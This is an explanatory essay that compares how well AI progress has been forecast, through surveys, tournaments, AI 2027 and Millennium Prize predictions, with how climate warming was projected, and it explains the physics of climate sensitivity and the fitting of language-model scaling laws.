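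Across all the questions the organisers could grade, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. However, individual participants failed to beat either of two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change formula, but none that it beat the trend formula.

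This result is awkward for expert judgment, but we can infer less about AI from it than it might seem. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the formulas did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not occur, or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of no change would have done badly on MATH, where scores rose several-fold, and a forecaster extending the 2021 trend could not have anticipated Minerva.

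The organisers also found no link between participants' accuracy on these short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. This evidence therefore doesn't show that the participants who foresaw more of AI's progress are better at predicting the dangers of 2100.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited its readers to forecast how far AI would advance by the end of 2025 and received 421 responses. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

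The survey covered five benchmarks relevant to automating AI research. Two were FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people had checked for errors. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, where a score of 1 marks the level of human experts. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld tests simple computer tasks.

The median forecasts were good. They were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat too high on SWE-bench and too low on the other two. The largest miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 62% and the best system scored 82%. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents did not extrapolate the existing trend, and that others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might alarm regulators.

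The respondents' stated uncertainty was also about right on these benchmarks. The 80% intervals they gave contained the true value 70% to 87% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

Respondents did worse on the effects of AI outside the laboratory. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the 80% intervals included the actual figure. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But revenue grew 4.8-fold from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, and Epoch AI calculates that even a respondent who knew that figure and trebled it would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

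Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. The median respondent gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological, chemical and nuclear risks from medium to high, but it did. For the cybersecurity and autonomy ratings, the median respondent correctly thought an increase was more likely than not.

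### Skill scores for the 2025 forecasts

The climate skill score also works for these benchmarks if the baseline assumes that the benchmark score stays where it was at the time of the forecast. The baseline's error is then the actual change over the year.

On SWE-bench, the starting score was 55%, the median forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%. The forecast was off by 7.1 points and the score rose by 25.9 points, so the skill score was 1 − 7.1 ÷ 25.9, or 0.73. The skill scores in the table are this report's own calculations from Epoch AI's figures.

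| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Skill | Skill with the starting score after o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 | no new score |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 | no new score |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 | 0.96 |

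The last column keeps the same forecast and result but changes the baseline to the score of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, while the survey was open, and reported 71.7% on SWE-bench. From that score, the actual change over 2025 was only 9.2 points. The error of 7.1 points is more than three-quarters of that change, so the skill falls to 0.23.

The right baseline depends on whether a respondent knew about o3. The organisers added the o3 figures several weeks after the survey opened, and some respondents who explained their reasoning had clearly started from 55%. The fairer score is 0.73 for them and 0.23 for those who knew about o3.

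The near-perfect score on FrontierMath also came from pooling two groups of forecasts that erred in opposite directions. The median forecast before o3 was about 30% below the final result, and the median after it was about 10% above, but the pooled figure was very close to the result. As with Mitchell's 1970 climate projection, a high skill score does not show that the forecasters understood what was driving the change.

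The same formula gives the respondents a skill of 0.44 on revenue. On public concern the score is far below zero, because a forecast of no change would have been much closer.

### Why 0.79 for AI does not beat 0.69 for climate

The five scores in the first skill column average 0.79, compared with 0.69 for the 17 early climate projections. The higher average does not mean that AI is easier to predict than global temperature.

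The forecasters looked only one year ahead, while most of the climate projections covered between 16 and 35 years, long enough for a small error in the rate of warming to grow. One year also leaves little time for researchers to develop a new method and put it into widely used systems. A good result in one year is weak evidence of a good result in the next. In the 2021 contest the MATH forecast, also for about a year ahead, had a skill of only 0.13 by the same formula.

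Unlike temperature, four of the benchmarks have a ceiling, at 100%, which makes a respectable skill score easy to get. Someone who knew nothing about AI could have guessed that each system would close half the gap between its starting score and 100%. That rule gives 77.5% on SWE-bench, 67.5% on Cybench, about 62% on OSWorld and 51% on FrontierMath. These guesses have an average skill of 0.77, against 0.76 for the survey's median forecasts on the same four. Such a rule is easy to find after the event and might fail badly in another year, but it shows that a skill score in this range does not require much insight.

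The respondents also chose to take part. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. A group that expects fast progress will tend to look skilful in a year of fast progress. Within the group, though, respondents who gave earlier dates predicted the benchmark results no better than those who gave later ones. The figures are also medians of several hundred answers, whereas each climate score is for one published projection. The 2022 tournament showed how much more accurate a median can be than the individual forecasts behind it.

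A fairer baseline would extend the recent trend, as Epoch AI recommends elsewhere. For revenue, that means roughly tripling the starting figure. Tripling the outdated figure of $4.7 billion gives $14.1 billion, which is slightly less accurate than the median forecast of $16 billion. Tripling the corrected figure gives $19.2 billion, which is more accurate. The respondents therefore beat the trend only if it starts from the outdated figure, and most of them did not have the corrected one.

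### AI 2027

Most of the forecasts described so far were too low, but *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, overestimated progress in its first year. It describes month by month how AI might automate programming and then AI research, and reach superintelligence around the end of 2027.

The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the AI 2027 scenario. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

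This figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concerned computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. The AI Futures Project averaged by category so that those seven would not dominate. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group prefers the lower, category-averaged figure because it is mostly uncertain about what a given amount of computing power will achieve, rather than how much there will be.

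The individual results vary widely:

- The scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Against a baseline of no change, that forecast has a skill of about −3.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, a little ahead of the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion by October, whereas leading companies in the scenario had done so by June.
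- The boost that AI gives to AI research was well behind, mainly because the group now thinks it had overestimated how large the boost already was at the start.

The result for time horizons depends on which forecast path it is compared with. The 80% time horizon on programming tasks grew 1.04 times as fast as a central path in the group's forecasting model. But the graph published with the scenario contained an error, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as the path on that graph.

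The group says most of the scenario's descriptive predictions held up. AI agents appeared, impressed people in demonstrations and proved unreliable in practice. Such predictions are harder to get wrong than a percentage with a date, and the group was grading its own work. It concedes that one prediction, about how AI companies train their models to follow written rules, was already true when it published the scenario.

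If progress had continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from fully automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project moved that period to mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. This puts superintelligence about two and a half years later than in the scenario, whose best-known claim is still untested.

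### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. The other six were therefore a natural way to check whether experts could foresee a major intellectual achievement by AI, rather than a higher score on an existing test.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from universities, industry and policy who make regular forecasts about AI. Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, 277 of them estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the problems. Their median answers were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public gave similar figures. But the experts disagreed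 widely. For 2030, a quarter of them put the chance at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

The first solution came within a year. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026), published on September 8, presents a proof that an internal AI system produced. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was the best-known open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments.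 Independent mathematicians verified the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

The panel's question is harder to grade because it defines success more strictly. It requires credible reports from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution. If the AI only assisted, a majority of five specialists must also agree that its contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. Under the prize rules, the institute waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped to run the panel, thought this left almost no chance of success by 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gave a probability of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

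On Mayland's reading, the 2027 question could still resolve as "no" even though AI has solved two of the problems, so a low forecast for 2027 may have been a good one. The 20% for 2030 is harder to defend this way, since the rules left more than three years for a solution to appear. The one earlier prize took seven years to award, which may have lowered some estimates. But many of the sceptics gave a different reason, writing that the problems required deep new concepts and that current AI could only recombine known techniques. One specialist thought the results current AI could obtain would be very easy for leading mathematicians.

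Other forecasts made the same kind of error. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035, though the question required the AI to work independently and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal.

A few people came much closer. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. A rival company solved it about two months later than he had suggested. Some of the panel's more optimistic members cited his remark as strong evidence. Others dismissed it as corporate promotion, and one pointed to the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was still very far from contributing anything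 serious to these problems.

Hassabis knew about unpublished work, which gave him an advantage over most of the panel. But inside knowledge did not always help. OpenAI set its new model to work on all six open problems on September 1, 2026, a week before it published the Navier–Stokes proof. "We didn't expect it to solve any," OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

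## Why could warming be calculated before it was observed?

In 1967, Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald's *Thermal Equilibrium of the Atmosphere with a Given Distribution of Relative Humidity* calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 2°C. Thermometers showed no clear warming trend to extrapolate at the time. The calculation relied on laboratory measurements of how gases absorb radiation, and on a few assumptions about how air carries heat and moisture. OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, had no formula for predicting which mathematical problems their new system would solve.

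Climate projections still rest on this physics. Scientists know how much doubling carbon dioxide changes the Earth's energy balance to within about 12%, but they know the eventual warming much less precisely.

### How carbon dioxide warms the surface

Sunlight passes fairly easily through the air and heats the land and sea, which give off the energy as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared more effectively than it absorbs sunlight, as *Fermi Resonance and the Quantum Mechanical Basis of Global Warming* (2024) explains. Carbon dioxide also emits infrared, and emits less when cold.

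At the wavelengths that carbon dioxide absorbs strongly, radiation from the ground cannot escape directly to space. The radiation that reaches space comes from higher up, where there is too little gas overhead to stop it. Adding carbon dioxide raises that level. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, air gets colder with height, so the radiation now comes from colder air, which emits less. The Earth then takes in more energy than it gives off, and this difference is called the radiative forcing.

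Rising air carries heat upward so readily that a large temperature gap between the ground and the air above it cannot last, so the surface and the troposphere warm together until the two flows balance again. Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy (2022), in *Manabe's Radiative–Convective Equilibrium*, attribute much of the early confusion about carbon dioxide to calculations that ignored this and balanced the energy flows only at the ground. Fritz Möller did such a calculation in 1963. His results depended so heavily on his assumptions that he called the whole theory "very questionable", according to John Mitchell in *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science*.

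### Why forcing grows with the logarithm of concentration

Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same forcing, whether the concentration goes from 200 to 400 parts per million or from 400 to 800. *Why the Forcing from Carbon Dioxide Scales as the Logarithm* (Romps, Seeley and Edman, 2022) traces this to the shape of one band of infrared wavelengths, centred on 15 micrometres, that produces nearly all of the forcing. A metre of surface air is almost opaque at the centre of the band, while radiation at the edges can pass through a whole dry atmosphere almost unhindered.

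In 1900 the physicist Knut Ångström argued that carbon dioxide already absorbed all the infrared it could, so more of it would make no difference. That is roughly true at the centre of the band but wrong towards the edges. There, absorption weakens by about the same factor with each equal step in frequency away from the centre. Suppose it halves with every step. Doubling the gas then makes the opaque part of the band one step wider on each side, however wide it was before. In the newly opaque part, radiation leaves from the cold stratosphere, the layer above the troposphere, instead of from the warm surface. Equal widening therefore blocks about an equal amount of energy, which gives a logarithm:

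ΔF ≈ 5.35 × ln(C ÷ C₀)

C₀ is the starting concentration of carbon dioxide, C is the new one, and ΔF is the forcing in watts per square metre. The IPCC's 2001 *Working Group I* report lists this formula with the constant 5.35, which Myhre and colleagues derived in 1998 from detailed radiation calculations. For a doubling of carbon dioxide, the formula gives 5.35 × 0.693, or about 3.7 watts per square metre.

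Earlier IPCC reports used a larger constant. Hausfather notes that the 1995 projection assumed 4.37 watts per square metre for a doubling. Even this well-understood step therefore once contained an error of nearly a fifth. The formula is also only an approximation. Etminan (2016) proposed a replacement that differs from the IPCC's value by less than 1% for 1750 to 2011, but by about 10% at 2,000 parts per million, nearly five times today's concentration.

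### The calculation of 1967

Manabe and Wetherald modelled a single column of air representing the global average. They calculated how much radiation water vapour, carbon dioxide and ozone would absorb and emit at each height. Wherever the temperature fell by more than 6.5°C per kilometre of height, the model moved heat upward to bring the drop back to 6.5°C, which imitated the effect of rising air. They repeated these steps until the column lost as much energy to space as it received.

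Their most important assumption concerned water vapour, which is itself a strong greenhouse gas. They kept relative humidity fixed, so the air always held the same fraction of the maximum vapour it could hold. Warmer air can hold more, so warming added vapour, which caused further warming. This made the surface temperature almost twice as sensitive to carbon dioxide as when they fixed the amount of vapour instead. They supported the assumption by pointing out that relative humidity changes little between summer and winter.

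This procedure did not require a record of past warming, whereas AI scaling laws are curves fitted to the results of earlier training runs.

The 1967 model benefited from some luck. It left out changes in clouds and the loss of reflective snow and ice, both of which add to warming. Jeevanjee and colleagues found that errors in its radiation calculations happened to offset these omissions, so its result for a cloudless sky was close to the modern estimate of 3°C. The researchers consider the model's basic assumptions sound, and later models and observations have repeatedly supported its assumption about humidity.

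### From forcing to warming

Water vapour is an example of a feedback, a change that warming causes and that then increases or reduces the warming. Climate scientists combine all the feedbacks into one number, the extra energy the Earth sends to space for each degree it warms. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, the relevant chapter of the IPCC's 2021 report, give a best estimate equivalent to 1.3 watts per square metre. They put the forcing from a doubling at 3.93, slightly above the formula's 3.7, because they include rapid changes in clouds and air temperature that happen before the surface warms. The planet regains its balance when:

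warming = 3.93 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3°C

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the eventual warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Without feedbacks, the Earth would emit about 3.2 more watts per square metre to space for each degree of warming, and a doubling would warm it by only about 1.2°C.

The oceans take centuries to warm fully, so the transient climate response (TCR) is smaller, with a best estimate of 1.8°C. A planet that has warmed by 1.8°C emits about 2.3 more watts per square metre (1.3 × 1.8). Nearly all of the remaining 1.6 watts of the original 3.9 is still heating the oceans.

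### A worked example, 1970 to 2017

The air contained about 326 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 1970 and about 407 in 2017. The forcing and the resulting warming are:

ΔF ≈ 5.35 × ln(407 ÷ 326) ≈ 1.19 watts per square metre

warming ≈ 1.8 × 1.19 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 0.6°C

An error in the constant 5.35 would not affect this answer, because the 3.7 comes from the same formula and the constant cancels out. The answer depends only on the two concentrations and the TCR. The IPCC's likely range for the TCR, 1.4 to 2.2°C, gives 0.45 to 0.7°C of warming.

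The world warmed by about 0.85°C between 1970 and 2016. For carbon dioxide to have caused all of this warming, the TCR would have to be about 2.7°C, which is above even the IPCC's very likely range of 1.2 to 2.4°C. Other greenhouse gases, such as methane, nitrous oxide and halocarbons, must therefore have contributed. All greenhouse gases together added about 0.45 watts per square metre per decade, or 2.1 over the 47 years. With a TCR of 1.8°C, that gives 1.0°C of warming, which is more than was observed.

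Aerosol cooling probably explains most of the excess. If it grew as fast as Hansen's group believes, the net forcing was only about 1.4 watts per square metre and the expected warming is 0.7°C. The observed warming lies between the two results. In 2017 Hausfather wrote that aerosols had largely cancelled the effect of the other gases since 1970, but warned that estimates of the aerosol effect were very uncertain. Complete cancellation would return the expected warming to 0.6°C and leave a quarter of a degree unexplained. Natural variability could explain part of that gap, because a strong El Niño raised temperatures in 2015 and 2016, but a trend over nearly five decades averages out most such swings.

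### Clouds, aerosols and the range of climate sensitivity

Clouds are the largest source of uncertainty about feedbacks. Forster and colleagues estimate that changes in clouds trap an extra 0.42 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, with a very likely range of −0.10 to 0.94. If we change only this number in the division above, the sensitivity falls to 2.2°C at the low end of the range and rises to 5.0°C at the high end. The increase is larger than the decrease because stronger feedbacks make the divisor smaller, and the same error changes the result more when the divisor is small.

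Aerosols make it hard to narrow the range using past warming, as the dispute over Hansen's estimates showed. Their forcing from 1750 to 2019 was somewhere between −1.7 and −0.4 watts per square metre, a wider range than the 1.90 to 2.41 for carbon dioxide.

The usual range for climate sensitivity stayed close to 1.5 to 4.5°C from 1979 through the IPCC's 2013 report. The 2021 report narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C by combining four kinds of evidence.

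| Evidence | Best estimate of sensitivity | Very likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of individual feedbacks | 3.4°C | 2.1 to 7.7°C |
| Warming since thermometer records began | 2.5 to 3.5°C | above 1.8°C |
| Ancient climates | 3.3 to 3.4°C | above 1.5°C |
| Emergent constraints | 2.4 to 3.3°C | 1.5 to 5.0°C |
| Combined | 3°C | 2 to 5°C |

To find an emergent constraint, researchers look for a measurable quantity, such as warming since the 1970s, that tends to be larger in models with higher climate sensitivity. They then use the observed value to judge which sensitivities are plausible.

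The combined range is narrower than most of the separate ones because a value has to be plausible on all the evidence at once. If two independent studies each make a sensitivity below 2°C unlikely, together they make it even less likely. The evidence is not fully independent, since some of the emergent constraints use the same temperature record as the second row. But Forster and colleagues note that the upper limit is still close to 5°C without the emergent constraints. They have only medium confidence in that limit, partly because the pattern of ocean warming may change in ways that make clouds amplify future warming more than they have so far.

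### Tuning and the models that ran too hot

A climate model divides the atmosphere into cells much larger than a typical cloud, so modellers represent clouds with simplified formulas that contain adjustable numbers. They tune those numbers until the model behaves realistically. This part of climate modelling is empirical, and outsiders often cannot tell what information went into it. Modelling groups may retune or abandon a version that gives odd results before anyone publishes it, and some groups may have taken past warming into account. Many models also share code, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be.

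Some models in the latest full generation, known as CMIP6 after the sixth round of an international comparison project, were too sensitive. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022) reports that 18% of CMIP6 models had a climate sensitivity above 5°C, and that 27% were more sensitive than any model in the previous generation. In some cases, sensitivity rose because modellers had corrected the mixture of ice and liquid water in clouds outside the tropics to match satellite observations, and the corrected clouds amplified warming more strongly.

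Several of these models still reproduced the warming since the 19th century because strong aerosol cooling offset their high sensitivity. The period since the 1970s is a better test because the two errors can't cancel as much, and most of the highly sensitive models warmed too much over that period.

In earlier reports, the IPCC mostly averaged the models, treating each as equally valid. For the 2021 report, it stopped counting the models' own sensitivities as evidence. Its scientists combined three studies that weighted models by how well they matched observed warming with a simpler model that used the sensitivity range in the table. The resulting projections for 2100 are 0.2 to 0.7°C cooler than the plain CMIP6 average, depending on the emissions scenario. According to Carbon Brief, researchers can get nearly the same result by discarding every model with a TCR outside 1.4 to 2.2°C, which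 removes about 40% of them. The hot models remain useful for studying unlikely but severe outcomes.

This correction relied on evidence from outside the models. Without that evidence, researchers would have had to either take a plain average of the models or guess.

### How to test a science that has one planet

The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in June 1991 gave climate scientists something close to the planet-wide experiment they cannot run themselves. It put a huge cloud of reflective particles into the stratosphere. Hansen's group estimated the eruption's forcing at about 1.7 times that of El Chichón in 1982 and ran the model it had used for its 1988 warming projections. In *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption*, Hansen, Lacis and colleagues (1992) forecast that strong cooling would begin in late 1991 and peak in late 1992, and that record warmth would return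 later in the decade.

The forecast was largely correct. In *A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation* (1996), the group compared it with observations and found that the surface and lower atmosphere had cooled by about half a degree, somewhat less than forecast. The stratosphere warmed by a few degrees, as expected, but stayed warm longer than forecast. Record global temperatures returned before the end of the 1990s.

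However, the eruption provides little information about long-term sensitivity. The particles fell out of the atmosphere within a few years, before the deep ocean could respond, and Hansen's group acknowledged that such a brief response depends only weakly on equilibrium sensitivity. A later estimate of sensitivity based on Pinatubo was 2.4°C, with a range of 1.7 to 4.1°C.

Pinatubo was a better test of the 1967 assumption about humidity. If warming adds water vapour to the air, cooling should remove it, and after the eruption the amount fell by about 3%. *Global Cooling After the Eruption of Mount Pinatubo* (Soden, Wetherald and colleagues, 2002) reproduced this drying in a model. The model cooled less when its water vapour feedback was switched off, which showed that the drying had amplified the cooling.

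To study changes that last long enough to involve the deep ocean, scientists use ancient climates. They estimate past temperatures from indirect evidence, such as the chemistry of sediments, and compare them with the greenhouse gases and ice sheets of the time. Forster and colleagues checked CMIP6 models against the last ice age and two much older warm periods. The few highly sensitive models that had simulated these periods produced temperatures outside the very likely range, and the one model with very low sensitivity produced temperatures outside that range or at its edge. Uncertainty in the estimates of past temperature weakens this test, since researchers still revise them by a degree or more.

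Another test is whether the atmosphere shows a pattern that only one cause would produce. Manabe and Wetherald found that doubling carbon dioxide in their 1967 model warmed the troposphere but cooled the stratosphere, where extra carbon dioxide mainly helps the thin air lose heat to space. A brighter sun would have warmed both. Satellites and other instruments later recorded the stratospheric cooling. Ozone loss also cools the stratosphere and accounts for most of the cooling in its lower part, so the upper stratosphere provides clearer evidence for carbon dioxide.

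## What do AI scaling laws predict, and what do they rest on?

Scaling laws predict a language model's pretraining loss from its size, the amount of text it learns from and the compute used to train it. Researchers found them by training hundreds of models and fitting curves to the results. One recent forecast came within 0.2% of a model's final loss, even though training that model used 300 times more compute than the largest run used to make the forecast.

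Researchers fit the numbers in these formulas to earlier training runs, so long extrapolations are fragile. Curves that fit the results from the same small models equally well can differ by a factor of 100 in how much compute they predict a better model will need.

### The power laws of 2020

Hestness and colleagues reported in 2017 that the error of neural networks falls smoothly as they learn from more data. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, extended this finding to model size and the amount of computation used in training. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on up to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

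When only the model's size held it back, the loss followed a power law:

L = (N₀ ÷ N)^0.076

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and N₀ is a fitted constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whatever the model's starting size. The exponent was 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11%. Other design choices mattered little, so a forecaster could ignore most of them. For example, varying the ratio of a model's width to its depth 40-fold had only a slight effect on the loss.

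Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how best to use additional compute. They found that the best model size grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.73, so most of any increase in compute should go into larger models. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and a later model from Microsoft and Nvidia had three times as many parameters but was trained on slightly less text.

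Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws would eventually contradict each other. If the amount of text grew this slowly, the loss predicted from compute would fall below the lowest loss that the text allowed. The two curves crossed at roughly 10²⁴ operations, give or take a factor of ten. The team expected the laws to fail at or before that point, which they thought was many orders of magnitude away. Within about two years, DeepMind had replaced the rule about text and trained a model with about 6 × 10²³ operations.

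### Hoffmann's formula and a worked example

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, most of them larger than Kaplan's. They fitted a formula with three terms:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

- L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because nobody can always guess the next word of a text.
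- A ÷ N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B ÷ D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. Its successor, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the two models used similar amounts of compute. For Chinchilla, the formula gives:

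L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ (70 × 10⁹)^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Extra loss from limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss, published constants | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Predicted loss, corrected constants (explained below) | 2.00 | 1.97 |

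The smaller model, Chinchilla, should therefore predict text more accurately than Gopher, and it did so on every part of the Pile, a large test collection.

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed budget. With the same compute, a model that is 1% larger can learn from only 1% less text. The loss is lowest where a 1% increase in either would help equally, which happens when:

αA ÷ N^α = βB ÷ D^β

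For Gopher, the left side is about 0.018 and the right side about 0.070, so extra text would have helped about four times as much as extra parameters. The equation implies that the best model size grows in proportion to compute raised to the power β ÷ (α + β). If the two exponents are equal, this power is 0.5, and ten times the compute should go to a model 3.2 times as large, trained on 3.2 times as much text. Under Kaplan's rule, the model would be 5.5 times as large, with 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the power in three ways and got values from 0.46 to 0.50.

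### An error in the published constants

For Chinchilla, the same balance test gives 0.028 for parameters and 0.046 for text, so by DeepMind's formula the model should have been even smaller and trained on more text. The optimal ratio under the formula is about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla used 20, the ratio that DeepMind's two other methods supported.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found out why in *Chinchilla Scaling* by reconstructing 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph and fitting the formula again. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit, as a member of the original team confirmed. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error, inflating the text term by about 13% for a typical dataset. DeepMind had also reported a range of only 0.454 to 0.455 for the allocation power. Besiroglu and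 colleagues calculated that this precision would require about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind probably had fewer than 500.

Their corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these, the two sides of the balance equation are almost equal for Chinchilla, at about 0.028 each, and the recommended ratio returns to about 20.

The correction changes Chinchilla's predicted loss by less than 2%, but its effect grows as the formula is extrapolated to larger models and more data. For a model ten times larger than Chinchilla, trained on ten times as much text and therefore with 100 times the compute, the predicted loss is 1.81 with the published constants and 1.89 with the corrected ones. The 1.81 prediction is slightly below 1.82, the corrected fit's estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach, although that estimate has a standard error of 0.03.

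### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

DeepMind blamed the disagreement on how Kaplan's team scheduled the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of training, but Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run, so short runs ended before the rate had come down.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced the original power of 0.88 from Kaplan's team, which a later correction reduced to 0.73, and then changed the method step by step.

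| Method | Power by which the best model size grows with compute |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Compute used by the model's last layer included | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up at the start of training | 0.60 |
| Learning rate lowered to suit each run's length | 0.57 |
| Settings tuned for each model size, learning rate not lowered at the end | 0.50 |

DeepMind's explanation accounted for only a small part of the gap. The larger causes all affected small models more than large ones. Leaving out the last layer understated compute by about 10% for the largest models and about 90% for the smallest. The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from zero, had a fixed length, and the smallest models reached their best stopping point before it ended.

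An error of this kind tilts the fitted line, so predictions get worse the further the line is extended. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, showed this by deliberately adding errors to the model sizes in DeepMind's data. When they multiplied every size by the same factor, the best ratio of tokens to parameters changed but stayed constant as compute grew. When they added a fixed number to every size, which distorts small models most, the ratio drifted as compute grew. They also found that DeepMind's real parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but the ratio stayed at about 20 under all three ways of counting.

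Fits to small models can be misleading even when nobody has made a mistake. The formula for the best model size assumes a straight line, but Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curve in their results. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted the allocation rule to 245 of their runs and found a power of 0.48. When the fit included only the 221 models with up to 4 billion parameters, the power was 0.67, not far from Kaplan's 0.73.

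Mistakes in allocation waste less compute than these differences suggest, because the loss changes slowly near its lowest point. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, found that the most widely used fitting method gives biased answers even on perfect, artificial data. Applied to the test runs for Meta's Llama 3, the method overestimated the best amount of text by about 60%. Following that estimate would have wasted only 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million. A forecaster can therefore be quite wrong about the best allocation and still predict a model's loss well.

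### How far forecasts of loss have reached

The best-known forecast is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Shortly after training began, the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code from the results of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. It used a simpler curve, L = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is compute, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The final loss was very close to the prediction. OpenAI did not publish the model's size, data or compute, so outsiders could not reproduce the forecast.

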